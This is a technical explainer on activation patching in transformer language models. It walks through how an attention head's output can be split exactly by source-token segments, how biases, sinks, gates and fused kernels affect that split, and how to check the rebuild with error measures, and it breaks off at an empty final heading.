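# Splitting an attention head's output by source token for activation patching

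## Attention heads, source positions and activation patching

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. It carries information from some tokens of a text to others. Even a fairly small model, Llama 3.1-8B, has 32 layers with 32 heads in each (Wessel, 2026, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*).

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one internal quantity from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. That quantity is often the whole output of an attention head. Splitting the output by source token lets the researcher replace only the part that comes from one stretch of the prompt, such as a retrieved document.

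### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3.1-8B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. At any depth, the vector at a position is the token's original vector plus whatever the earlier layers have added there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

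Each layer has an attention part, which contains the heads, and a feed-forward network (MLP). Only attention can move information between tokens, because the MLP processes each position separately and identically. If the model's next word depends on a name in the middle of the prompt, one or more heads have moved information about that name to later positions, perhaps through other tokens along the way.

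After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities for the next token, the model applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change these probabilities, so differences between logits are more informative than the logits themselves.

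### What one head does at one position

When an attention head writes to a position t, t is the destination position, and the positions the head reads from are its source positions. In a model that generates text from left to right, the source positions are t itself and every position before it.

The head starts from the residual stream, which most models first rescale. Write x for the rescaled vector. With three matrices that the model learned in training, the head computes a query at the destination position, and a key and a value at each source position j:

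$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

All three are much shorter than the residual stream (128 numbers in Llama 3.1-8B). The query and the keys settle where the head reads. For each source position the head takes the dot product of query and key, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides it by the square root of their length d:

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

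Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, added the division because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where training barely moves. They also set the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which puts those positions out of reach. (Many current models rotate queries and keys according to their position as well. That changes the scores and leaves the values alone.)

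A softmax over the scores then gives the attention weights, one non-negative number per source position. The weights sum to one, so raising one score lowers the weights at all other positions. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises to 2, the weights become about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and the first position loses more than a third of its weight although its score did not change. A change in one part of a prompt can therefore alter how much a head attends to another part.

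Next the head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results to get the head output, z. This vector is still short, so the output projection matrix $W_O$ maps it to the full width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream at position t.

Vaswani and colleagues describe that last step a little differently, with the layer joining the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and summing the results. This equivalence lets a researcher edit one head without changing the others. Elhage and colleagues call z the "result vector", and some papers use "head output" for the vector after the projection. The two vectors have different lengths, so the distinction matters when reading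 code.

Attention weights show only how much a head draws from each source position, while the value vectors and output projection determine what it writes to the destination. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) point out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that two heads with identical attention patterns can pass on entirely different information from the same positions.

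### Activation patching, step by step

An activation is any number or vector that the model computes between the prompt and its answer, such as the residual stream at some layer and position, the output of an MLP or attention head, or a single key. Patching replaces one activation and lets the rest of the computation run. Researchers also call this causal tracing or interchange intervention.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment needs three runs of the model, or forward passes:

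1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations. This is the donor run.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt without any edit and record the logits. This is the recipient run, as it stands before patching.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one from the donor run. Everything that depends on that activation now follows from the donor's version, and everything else stays as it was.

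If the model answers "Rome" in the second run and "Paris" in the third, the activation carried enough information to change the answer.

Many papers call the run that activations are copied from the "source" and the edited run the "target" or "destination". This can confuse newcomers because "source" and "destination" also refer to token positions in attention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use both words for runs in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, but warn that the two uses are unrelated. The ambiguity is worse when patching by source position, since one sentence may need both meanings. Calling the runs "donor" and "recipient" avoids this problem.

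An answer rarely flips outright from a single patch, so researchers want a score that registers partial movement. The usual one is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it by the gap between the two unedited runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 4 in the donor run, −3 in the recipient run and 0.5 after the patch. The effect is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5, so the patch moved the difference halfway from the recipient's value to the donor's. An effect of zero would mean the patch did not change the difference, and an effect of one would mean it fully reproduced the donor's preference.

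Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Paris" because components add to the residual stream, and an addition there becomes, roughly, an addition to the logits, whereas the same increase of 2 in a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both cities' logits equally, such as a component that raises the logits of all place names. However, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit of the recipient's top answer, which looks like movement towards the donor's. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

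The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary", and a second version in which Mary gives the bag and the correct next word is "John". Patching between the two can locate information about who gives the bag, but not whatever makes the model produce a name at all, because that is the same in both prompts. Matched prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has an obvious counterpart in the other.

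What a patch tests also depends on its direction. When one prompt produces the behaviour of interest and the other does not, copying an activation from the first into the second tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the model needs the activation being replaced to keep the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If two heads each carry the answer independently, restoring either may be enough, while breaking only one may have no effect.

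### What a whole-head patch leaves open

Suppose a prompt is written in the style of a retrieval system, which fetches a document and gives it to the model. The prompt contains an instruction to answer from the document, the document "The meeting is in Lisbon", and the question "Where is the meeting?" The donor prompt is identical except that it has Oslo in place of Lisbon. A researcher copies the whole output of a head in one of the later layers, at the last token, from the Oslo run into the Lisbon run. The logit difference moves most of the way to its value in the Oslo run.

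The patch shows that the head matters, but not where it read the relevant information. The head may have read the city at the word "Lisbon" in the document. But the question comes after the document, so heads in earlier layers may already have copied the city into the residual stream at "meeting" or at the question mark. The late head could then read it from the question without attending to the document. Because attention weights compete, the change of city may also have shifted how much the head reads from each part of the prompt, and the donor's head output includes that shift. All of these effects end up in one vector z, so patching z moves them together.

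Someone who concludes that this head reads from the document might try to stop the answer by blocking the head's attention to the document. This may change very little if the information about the city was already stored at the question mark. The whole-head patch is even more ambiguous when the two prompts differ in their questions as well as their documents, because it could have transferred either a fact from the document or a representation of what the question asks for.

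The easiest way to examine which source tokens a head reads from is to look at its attention weights. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), which studies questions that need several documents, divides each prompt into task instruction, question, answer options and document blocks, and averages the attention weights over each block. This is useful for seeing where heads read, but it can't distinguish a document that supplies the answer from one that gets a lot of weight and supplies nothing relevant, because the calculation doesn't include the value vectors.

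Automated searches for the components behind a behaviour often ignore token position. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) criticise such searches for treating a component as equally relevant at every token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own search, which makes one decision per connection for all positions and so cannot detect when two groups of prompts use the same connection at different positions. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) states that, for factual recall, it is unclear how the information that attention carries is divided among source tokens.

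Some researchers already work at a finer grain. Haklay and colleagues estimate the effect of the query, key and value links between individual positions, and group tokens into named spans so that prompts of different lengths can be compared. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a study of models that take images as well as text, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) patch whole head outputs. They then patch the values that heads read from earlier tokens, one token at a time, to find out where the information came from. Patching by segment is a similar method that uses a stretch of the prompt as its unit.

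### The idea and the procedure

An attention head's output is a weighted sum with one term for each source position. A researcher can therefore split it exactly into the part from the document and the part from everywhere else, replace only the document's part, and continue the forward pass.

In practice the work goes in this order:

1. Choose two matched prompts, a score such as the logit difference, and the heads and destination positions to examine.
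2. Record the attention weights and value vectors in both runs, and check that they rebuild the head output that the model actually computed.
3. Divide the source positions into segments (instruction, document, question, and anything else the prompt contains) so that every position belongs to exactly one.
4. Compute what each segment contributes to the head output, and use the result to choose what to patch.
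5. Run the recipient prompt again with one segment's contribution swapped for the donor's, and measure the score.
6. Trace the contribution back through earlier layers, since the place where a head reads a piece of information need not be the place where it entered the prompt.

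## Writing a head's output as a sum over source positions

Write $s_j$ for a head's score at source position j and $a_j$ for its attention weight there, dropping the index of the destination position because that position stays the same throughout:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad z = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The right-hand equation is how the model computes the head output, so splitting z into the vectors $a_j v_j$ involves no approximation.

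Elhage and colleagues wrote attention this way in 2021, and papers that split heads by source position usually credit them. They argue that where a head reads is separate from what it carries. For a given attention weight, a source position's effect on the output depends only on what is at that position. They don't claim that the mathematics is new. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues had already rewritten attention as a sum over inputs in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), for the language model BERT and for a translation system.

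### A five-token example

In a smaller version of the Lisbon example, the prompt has five tokens and each value vector has two numbers. Position 1 holds the start token, a marker that comes before any text in many models. Positions 2 and 3 hold the document, and position 4 holds the question. Position 5 holds the current token and is the destination position.

| Position | Segment | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
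|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start token | 0.40 | (0.1, 0) | (0.04, 0) |
| 2 | document | 0.10 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| 3 | document | 0.20 | (2, −1) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| 4 | question | 0.25 | (−1, 2) | (−0.25, 0.5) |
| 5 | current token | 0.05 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.2) |

The weights sum to one, and the last column sums to z = (0.29, 0.5).

A segment contribution is the sum of the terms for the positions in a segment S:

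$$c_S = \sum_{j \in S} a_j v_j, \qquad z = \sum_S c_S$$

The second equation holds whenever the segments form a partition, meaning that every readable position is in exactly one of them. Addition allows any grouping, so the sum stays exact wherever the boundaries fall. Here the contributions are:

- start token: (0.04, 0)
- document: (0.5, −0.2)
- question: (−0.25, 0.5)
- current token: (0, 0.2)

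The start token has the largest weight but contributes almost nothing, because its value vector is so short. The current token has a weight of only 0.05 but contributes 0.2 of the 0.5 in the second coordinate. Contributions can also oppose each other, as in the first coordinate, where the question cancels half of the document's contribution of 0.5 and the total is only 0.29.

The fraction of z that came from the document is therefore undefined until we choose a way to turn vectors into numbers. Kobayashi and colleagues use the length of each weighted vector, while *Contribution Weights* (2026) also takes into account how well each vector lines up with the total.

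Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used the same grouping to study how models recall facts. Their prompts look like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and they divide the tokens into the part before the subject, the subject, the relation ("is in the country of") and the final token. In the language model Pythia-2.8b, they found that some heads extract the correct attribute (Italy) more than the alternatives from the subject tokens, and also extract many countries from the relation tokens, often with some preference for the correct one. The head's total output combines these two contributions, and splitting it by source token separates them.

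### Through the output projection

The output projection $W_O$ is linear, so multiplying z by it gives the same result as multiplying each contribution and then adding up:

$$W_O z = W_O \sum_S c_S = \sum_S W_O c_S$$

So each segment also has an exact share in what the head writes. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers and $W_O$ maps a vector (x, y) to (x, 2y, x + y). The head then writes (0.29, 1, 0.79), which is the sum of these four vectors:

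- start token: (0.04, 0, 0.04)
- document: (0.5, −0.4, 0.3)
- question: (−0.25, 1, 0.25)
- current token: (0, 0.4, 0.2)

A researcher can therefore swap the document's contribution before or after the projection. The first option is to replace $c_S$ inside z and let the model apply the projection. The second is to project the difference between the new and old contributions and add the result to the attention layer's output. Both give the same residual stream in exact arithmetic.

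The heads in a layer add up in the same way, as the previous section described. If h numbers the heads and $b_O$ is the output bias, a constant vector that some models add after the projection, the whole attention layer writes

$$\sum_h \sum_S W_O^h c_S^h + b_O$$

With 32 heads and four segments, that is 128 vectors and one constant.

The numbers in $c_S$ mean little without the projection $W_O$. Doubling every value vector of a head and halving its $W_O$ doubles the contributions but leaves the vectors the head writes unchanged. More generally, any invertible matrix can be applied to the values without changing what the head writes, as long as $W_O$ undoes it. TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording and editing a model's activations, has an experimental option that uses this freedom. According to *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the option picks new matrices so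 that z has the same length as the vector the head writes. Contributions from two runs can therefore be compared or swapped only if both runs use the same version of the weights.

### Value biases and the output bias

Elhage and colleagues leave biases out of their equations, on the grounds that a bias is equivalent to an ordinary weight acting on an extra input that always equals one. For patching by segment the biases need more care. GPT-2, for example, adds a learned constant vector b to every value vector of a head. Write $u_j$ for the part that depends on the text:

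$$v_j = u_j + b, \qquad u_j = W_V x_j$$

Each segment contribution then contains some of the bias. How much depends on the segment's attention mass $m_S$, the sum of its attention weights:

$$c_S = \sum_{j \in S} a_j u_j + m_S\, b$$

Adding up the segments gives $z = \sum_j a_j u_j + b$, because the masses sum to one. The head output therefore contains $b$ exactly once, regardless of the prompt or where the head attends.

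*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) works through an example of this for a head in the first layer of a small transformer. The projected value vector at each position is very nearly the sum of a constant, a code for the token and a code for the position. (Interaction between token and position accounts for less than 0.002 per cent of the variance in one model.) The head spreads its attention almost evenly, so its output is the constant at full size plus the average token code and the average position code, which are smaller than the individual codes.

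The model adds the output bias $b_O$ after the projection, without multiplying it by any attention weight, and all the heads in the layer share it. It therefore doesn't belong to any source position or segment, and an exact decomposition has to include it as a separate term.

Since b reaches the output in full every time, it can also move out of the heads altogether. Set b to zero in every head and add its projected value to the output bias:

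$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_h W_O^h b^h$$

This is bias folding. It leaves the layer's output as it was and changes every segment contribution by $-m_S b$. Suppose the value vectors in the five-token example include a bias of (1, 0):

| Segment | Attention mass | Contribution, bias included | Contribution, bias folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.40 | (0.04, 0) | (−0.36, 0) |
| document | 0.30 | (0.5, −0.2) | (0.2, −0.2) |
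| question | 0.25 | (−0.25, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| current token | 0.05 | (0, 0.2) | (−0.05, 0.2) |
| total | 1.00 | (0.29, 0.5) | (−0.71, 0.5) |

The two totals differ by exactly (1, 0), which the new output bias adds back after the projection. But the start token's contribution has grown from negligible to sizeable, and the document's first coordinate has shrunk by more than half. Ranking segments by these vectors could therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model on the same prompt.

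Both versions are exact. Kobayashi and colleagues keep the bias inside each source's term, which follows the model's computation. The argument for folding, given in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, is that the bias has a constant effect on the layer's output no matter which head it sits in, so leaving it there only makes heads harder to interpret. For questions about what the text supplies, folding seems more natural, because b would be there with any text. But folding stays exact only if the attention weights sum to one. If a model's softmax had an extra term in its denominator that corresponded to no position, the head would add less than the full b, by an amount that varied with the prompt.

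### What the software has already folded

It's easy to fold biases without noticing, because the older TransformerLens loader, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, does it by default. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a new loader that keeps a model's original weights and leaves such processing to the user. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the new loader leaves value biases in place until the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which folds them by default. The call overwrites the weights, so undoing it requires reloading the model. A script moved from the old loader to the new one can therefore produce different segment contributions for GPT-2 with no error message.

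A further constant can come from the LayerNorm before the attention layer. In GPT-2, LayerNorm centres and rescales the residual stream, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, and adds a learned constant vector. Multiplying this vector by $W_V$ gives a constant term in every value vector. TransformerLens can move this term into the value bias, which by itself leaves the value vectors unchanged. If the library then folds the value biases, it removes both constants from the heads' outputs. In that case, a researcher who subtracts only the model's original value bias from the original value vectors won't match the folded contributions. Moving the LayerNorm term can also create a value bias in a model that had none, such as GPT-Neo.

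Llama 3.1-8B has no value biases and a rescaling step that adds no constant, so none of this affects it.

### Where the bias cancels in a replacement

A researcher who patches a segment contribution can take the value vectors, the attention weights, or both from the donor run. The bias behaves differently in each case. Primes mark the donor's quantities, and we assume the two prompts line up token by token.

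Value-only replacement keeps the recipient's attention weights and uses the donor's value vectors. It changes z by

$$\sum_{j \in S} a_j (v'_j - v_j) = \sum_{j \in S} a_j (u'_j - u_j)$$

Both value vectors contain the same b, so it cancels in their difference, and the edit is the same with folded or unfolded biases. Gandikota and colleagues use this form when they patch the values that a head reads. They add the weighted difference between the new and old value vectors to the head's output and keep the edited run's own attention weights.

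Weight-only replacement does the opposite, keeping the recipient's value vectors and using the donor's weights:

$$\sum_{j \in S} (a'_j - a_j)\, v_j = \sum_{j \in S} (a'_j - a_j)\, u_j + (m'_S - m_S)\, b$$

The bias now cancels only if the segment has the same attention mass in both runs. Suppose the attention mass on the document is 0.50 in the donor run and 0.30 in the recipient run. If the bias of (1, 0) is still in the value vectors, the edit adds an extra (0.2, 0) to the head output. Folding the bias removes this extra term. The two edits are therefore different interventions and can give different logits, even though the unedited models are equivalent.

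This happens because the edit replaces the weights of only one segment. The recipient's weights outside the document sum to 0.70, so adding the donor's 0.50 brings the total to 1.20. An unfolded head then adds 1.2 times b, while a folded layer still adds b once. Replacing the weights of every segment at the same time would bring the sum back to one, and the bias would cancel.

Full replacement, which takes both weights and value vectors from the donor, has the same leftover term $(m'_S - m_S)\, b$. The effect of deleting a segment's contribution also depends on the convention. In the example, deleting the document's contribution removes (0.5, −0.2) if the bias is included and (0.2, −0.2) if it is folded.

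I expect folded biases to be the cleaner choice for any edit that changes the total attention weight, since the extra amount of b carries no information about the document. But if all the value vectors in a prompt share some component, changing the total weight scales that component just as it scales b, and folding the model's stored biases doesn't prevent this.

### What the sum doesn't separate

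The attention weights of all segments share one softmax denominator, so the document's contribution depends on the scores at every other position as well as its own. Rewriting the contribution shows where the dependence sits:

$$c_S = m_S\, \bar v_S, \qquad \bar v_S = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

The average $\bar v_S$ depends only on the segment's own scores and value vectors. In the example, the document's average is about (1.67, −0.67) and its mass is 0.30. If the scores in another segment rise and nothing else changes, the document's contribution gets shorter but keeps its direction.

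The split therefore describes what each segment supplied, given the attention weights in that run. It doesn't give the head output that the model would have computed without the document. Attention blocking comes closer because the softmax rescales the remaining weights. For the same reason, its result generally differs from subtracting $c_S$. Elhage and colleagues show the role of the weights with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to collect its attention patterns, then again with those patterns frozen. In their simplified models, which have no MLPs and ignore LayerNorm, the logits then become a linear function of the tokens.

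The value vectors also depend on other tokens in the prompt. If earlier heads have already copied information about the city to the question tokens, that information appears in the question tokens' terms of the sum.

The next rescaling step after the head divides the whole residual stream by one number, which depends on all the contributions together. Dividing each contribution by the number recorded in a given run keeps the sum exact. Chughtai and colleagues treat LayerNorm as a scaling factor in this way, and they note that the factor varies a little from prompt to prompt. Replacing one segment can also change the factor, which rescales the parts that nobody edited. In models such as OLMo 2, a rescaling step comes between the output projection and the residual stream, so the projected contributions sum exactly only up to that step.

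MLPs preserve additivity even less. Suppose a neuron reads the third number the head writes, subtracts 0.6, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This example ignores the rest of the residual stream and any rescaling. The head writes 0.79 there, so the neuron outputs 0.19. The four segments supply 0.04, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, none of which alone would produce a positive output. Removing any one of the document, the question or the current token reduces the output to zero. By this measure each of the three accounts for the full 0.19, and the sum doesn't determine how to divide the neuron's output among them.

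The last softmax, from logits to probabilities, causes the same difficulty. *TPA* (2025) detects hallucinations by tracing next-token probabilities to parts of a model. It splits an attention layer exactly into its heads, but the probability changes measured for each head separately don't add up to the change for the layer, so the method uses logits at that step instead.

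## Collecting weights and values and checking that they rebuild the output

Splitting a head's output by source position is exact only if the weights and value vectors are the ones the model used. Collecting them takes care because fast attention code never stores the weights, and several recent models compute something other than the plain weighted sum of value vectors. Mistakes are also easy to miss, since most still give a vector of the right length with believable numbers.

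Multiplying each recorded value vector by its recorded weight and summing over all source positions should reproduce the head output that the model computed in the same forward pass. Any difference is the reconstruction error. It makes sense to check this before dividing the prompt into segments, so that badly drawn segment boundaries can't cause a mismatch.

### Recording with hooks

A hook is a function that the software calls when the forward pass reaches a chosen point. It receives the activation at that point and can save it or return a replacement. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* demonstrates both uses on GPT-2 small with a 33-token sentence. Rebuilding a head output takes three tensors (arrays of numbers with several axes):

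| Quantity | Name in TransformerLens | Axes | Size for GPT-2 small, 33 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| value vectors | `v` | batch, position, head, head width | 1, 33, 12, 64 |
| attention weights | `pattern` | batch, head, destination, source | 1, 12, 33, 33 |
| head outputs | `z` | batch, position, head, head width | 1, 33, 12, 64 |

The head axis is third for values and outputs but second for weights. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), a listing of the code that stores recorded activations, calls keeping track of indexes and dimensions the biggest source of bugs. Swapped axes may not raise an error if the test prompt has as many tokens as the model has heads, so a prompt of a different length is safer.

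The rebuild itself takes a few lines:

```
# one layer, head h, destination position t (positions count from 0)
a = weights[0, h, t, :t+1]         # t+1 numbers
V = values[0, :t+1, kv(h), :]      # t+1 vectors
z = head_output[0, t, h, :]        # the vector entering the projection

a, V, z = to_float32(a, V, z)
z_rebuilt = sum over j of a[j] * V[j]
error = z_rebuilt - z
```

`kv(h)` is the index of the set of keys and values that head h reads, which in GPT-2 is h. The slice `:t+1` includes the destination position `t`, which is easy to leave out.

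The vector `z` has to come from the model's own forward pass, where it enters the output projection. Wessel records and patches head outputs there with the TransformerLens hook `hook_z`. Many models in Hugging Face's Transformers library have no separate hook for `z`. In those models, a PyTorch hook on the input of the output projection receives the concatenated outputs of all heads, and the researcher splits that vector into one piece per head.

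Saving every activation can use a lot of memory. The TransformerLens notebook shows how to save one named activation and stop the forward pass after the layer of interest. That is enough to rebuild the output, but a patching experiment must run the model through to the logits.

### Why fast attention code returns no weights

Most models now run attention in a fused kernel, a single GPU program that computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum without storing the intermediate results in main memory. FlashAttention is the best-known example. With an 8,192-token prompt and 32 heads, the full table of attention weights in one layer has about 2.1 billion entries, or 4.3 GB at two bytes each.

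A fused kernel avoids this by working through the source positions in blocks. For each destination position, it keeps the largest score so far (to stop the exponentials from overflowing), the sum of the exponentials, and the sum of the value vectors multiplied by those exponentials. When it finds a larger score, it rescales both sums. After the last block, it divides the vector sum by the sum of exponentials to get z. The final attention weight of an early position depends on scores computed later, and by then the kernel has discarded the early scores.

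One remedy is to switch to a slower attention path, usually called "eager", which stores the weights. *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives* (Huang, Chlon and colleagues, 2026) used eager attention in float32 for its experiments. The paths round differently, so the donor, recipient and patched runs should all use the same one.

The other remedy is to let the fused kernel run, save the queries and keys, and recompute only the rows of attention weights that are needed. For one destination position in the example above, the rows for all 32 heads together take about half a megabyte. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) does this in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The translation model, Gemma-4 E4B-it, runs in vLLM, which is fast serving software. The system decides whether a drafted word is safe to show by checking which words of the original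 sentence the model attended to.

Their procedure for recomputing a row has four steps:

1. Save the queries and keys as the attention kernel receives them, after any normalisation and after the rotation that encodes position.
2. Multiply each dot product by the model's own scaling factor, which need not be the usual one over the square root of the head width.
3. Apply the same masks as the kernel, including any limit on how far back the layer can read.
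4. Take the softmax over every readable position, and only then select the positions of interest.

The order in the last step matters because a softmax over only the sentence being translated would inflate that sentence's weights. In the diagnostic prompts, an average of only 17 per cent of the attention from drafted words went to that sentence, so its weights would have been roughly six times too large.

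Saving the queries and keys also required a workaround, because vLLM compiles the model into a fixed graph of operations and the compiler deletes operations whose results nothing uses. Fuxa and Macháček made their recording function return zeros and added them to the attention output. This kept the compiler from deleting the function and left the output identical, bit for bit. Their system took a median of 25.4 milliseconds per token, against 63.7 for eager attention in Transformers. Most of that speedup probably came from vLLM rather than from the recomputation, since recomputing rows within Transformers took 59.0 milliseconds.

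It's also possible to get segment contributions without any individual weights. Some fused kernels return the logarithm of the sum of exponentials along with their output. Run the kernel once over all readable positions and once over the segment alone, and call the two logarithms L and $L_S$. The second run also gives the segment's own weighted average $\bar v_S$ from the previous section, so that

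$$c_S = e^{L_S - L}\, \bar v_S$$

The factor $e^{L_S - L}$ is the segment's attention mass. This method saves memory when a document is long, but it can't show which token inside the document mattered.

### Models in which the plain sum fails

Even when the weights and values are recorded correctly, the rebuild can fail because the model computes the head's output differently from the formula used to rebuild it. Model code also changes between releases, so the rebuild test should take precedence over any written description of an architecture.

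In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, has 64 query heads and 8 key/value heads by default, according to Hugging Face's *GptOss*. The sum still holds for each query head if `kv(h)` picks the right set. Usually neighbouring heads share a set, so query heads 0 to 7 use set 0, heads 8 to 15 use set 1, and so on. Repeating the sets in the order 0 to 7, 0 to 7 gives a tensor of the same shape but matches most heads to the wrong values. Eight of the 64 heads, including head 0, would still get the right values, so a test on head 0 alone would pass. TransformerLens avoids the problem by making a separate copy of the key and value matrices for each query head. As Wessel notes, patching z also avoids it, because z belongs to one query head, whereas a set of values in the model's original layout belongs to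 several.

Some layers use a **sliding window**, which lets them read only a limited number of recent positions. The default window in gpt-oss is 128 tokens, and a setting lists which layers have one. In such a layer, a document that ends 300 tokens before the destination position contributes exactly zero. This is correct, although information from the document may still arrive through other positions. A recomputed row needs the same window, and errors that appear only in prompts above a certain length suggest that the window is missing. Software may also keep only the most recent keys and values in memory, in which case row 0 of the saved tensor is no longer position 0 of the prompt.

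**Learned sinks.** Many models put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens. MIT HAN Lab attributes this to the softmax, whose weights have to sum to one even when a head has nothing useful to read. gpt-oss gives each head another outlet, a learned number r that enters the denominator without belonging to any position:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{r} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

*Implementing Flash-Attention with Softmax Offset (Sinks)* describes the sink as an option to attend to nothing. Unsloth, which makes training software, reproduces code that appends the sink to the scores, takes the softmax, and then drops the extra column. The remaining weights sum to less than one, but multiplying the values by these weights and adding the results gives the exact output. Rescaling the weights or recomputing them without the sink would give the wrong output.

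Suppose a sink takes 20 per cent of the attention in the five-token example. All five weights shrink by a fifth, and z becomes (0.232, 0.4) instead of (0.29, 0.5). A rebuild that ignores the sink gives a vector that points in the right direction but is 25 per cent too long. Recording z too early causes the same error. Hugging Face notes that with Flex Attention, one of its fast kernels, the software applies the sink after the kernel has finished, using the logarithm L. This correction multiplies the kernel's output by $1/(1 + e^{r-L})$, so z has to be recorded after it. gpt-oss also has value biases by default, so folding them into the output bias is not exact for this model.

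**Gates.** *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* lists the gated attention of Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, as another response to heavy attention on the first token. A gate is a vector g that the model computes from the destination position. In the usual arrangement it multiplies the weighted sum coordinate by coordinate, just before the output projection. Since every source position gets the same gate, it passes through the sum:

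$$g \odot \sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j a_j\,(g \odot v_j)$$

The fix is to record the gate and multiply each segment's contribution by it. To check whether a model has such a gate, one can divide the vector entering the projection by the rebuilt one, coordinate by coordinate. If the gate comes from a sigmoid, the ratios all lie between zero and one and change with the destination position. This decomposition doesn't apply to most layers in Qwen3-Next, because they use linear attention, which has no softmax.

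Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 normalise the attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The head output z still rebuilds correctly, but the projected contributions add up to the layer's normalised output only after you divide each one by the normalisation divisor recorded in that run and apply the model's learned multipliers.

**Compressed values.** DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one short vector $\ell_j$ per source position and expands it into separate values for each head with a matrix, $v_j = W_{UV}\,\ell_j$. Faster implementations never carry out the expansion. They take the weighted sum of the short vectors and merge $W_{UV}$ into the output projection. A hook looking for value vectors then finds either nothing or vectors of an unexpected length. Because the expansion is linear, both routes give the same answer:

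$$\sum_j a_j\, W_{UV}\,\ell_j = W_{UV} \sum_j a_j\,\ell_j$$

A researcher can expand every $\ell_j$ first, or add up the short vectors for a segment and expand the result once.

### Measuring the mismatch

Write $\hat z$ for the rebuilt head output and z for the model's own. Three measures are common. The relative error is the length of the difference divided by the length of the original, and the maximum absolute difference is the largest gap in any single coordinate:

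$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}, \qquad \text{maximum difference} = \max_i |\hat z_i - z_i|$$

Cosine similarity compares directions only. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\cos(\hat z, z) = \frac{\hat z \cdot z}{\lVert \hat z \rVert\, \lVert z \rVert}$$

The table below applies them to the five-token example with a few deliberate faults, and with one harmless difference in the last row.

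| Fault | Rebuilt | Model's own | Relative error | Maximum difference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sink left out | (0.29, 0.5) | (0.232, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| gate of (0.5, 1) ignored | (0.29, 0.5) | (0.145, 0.5) | 0.28 | 0.145 | 0.97 |
| current token left out | (0.29, 0.3) | (0.29, 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| weights rounded to bfloat16 | (0.2905, 0.5) | (0.29, 0.5) | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |

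Cosine similarity is the weakest test of the three. It doesn't detect the sink error at all, and it gives a high score of 0.97 to two rebuilds that are badly wrong. The maximum difference is good for finding a single bad coordinate, but it is hard to interpret unless you know how large the coordinates normally are. Each measure should be computed separately for each head and destination position, since an average over a thousand heads can hide a few that are completely wrong.

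### How large an error to expect

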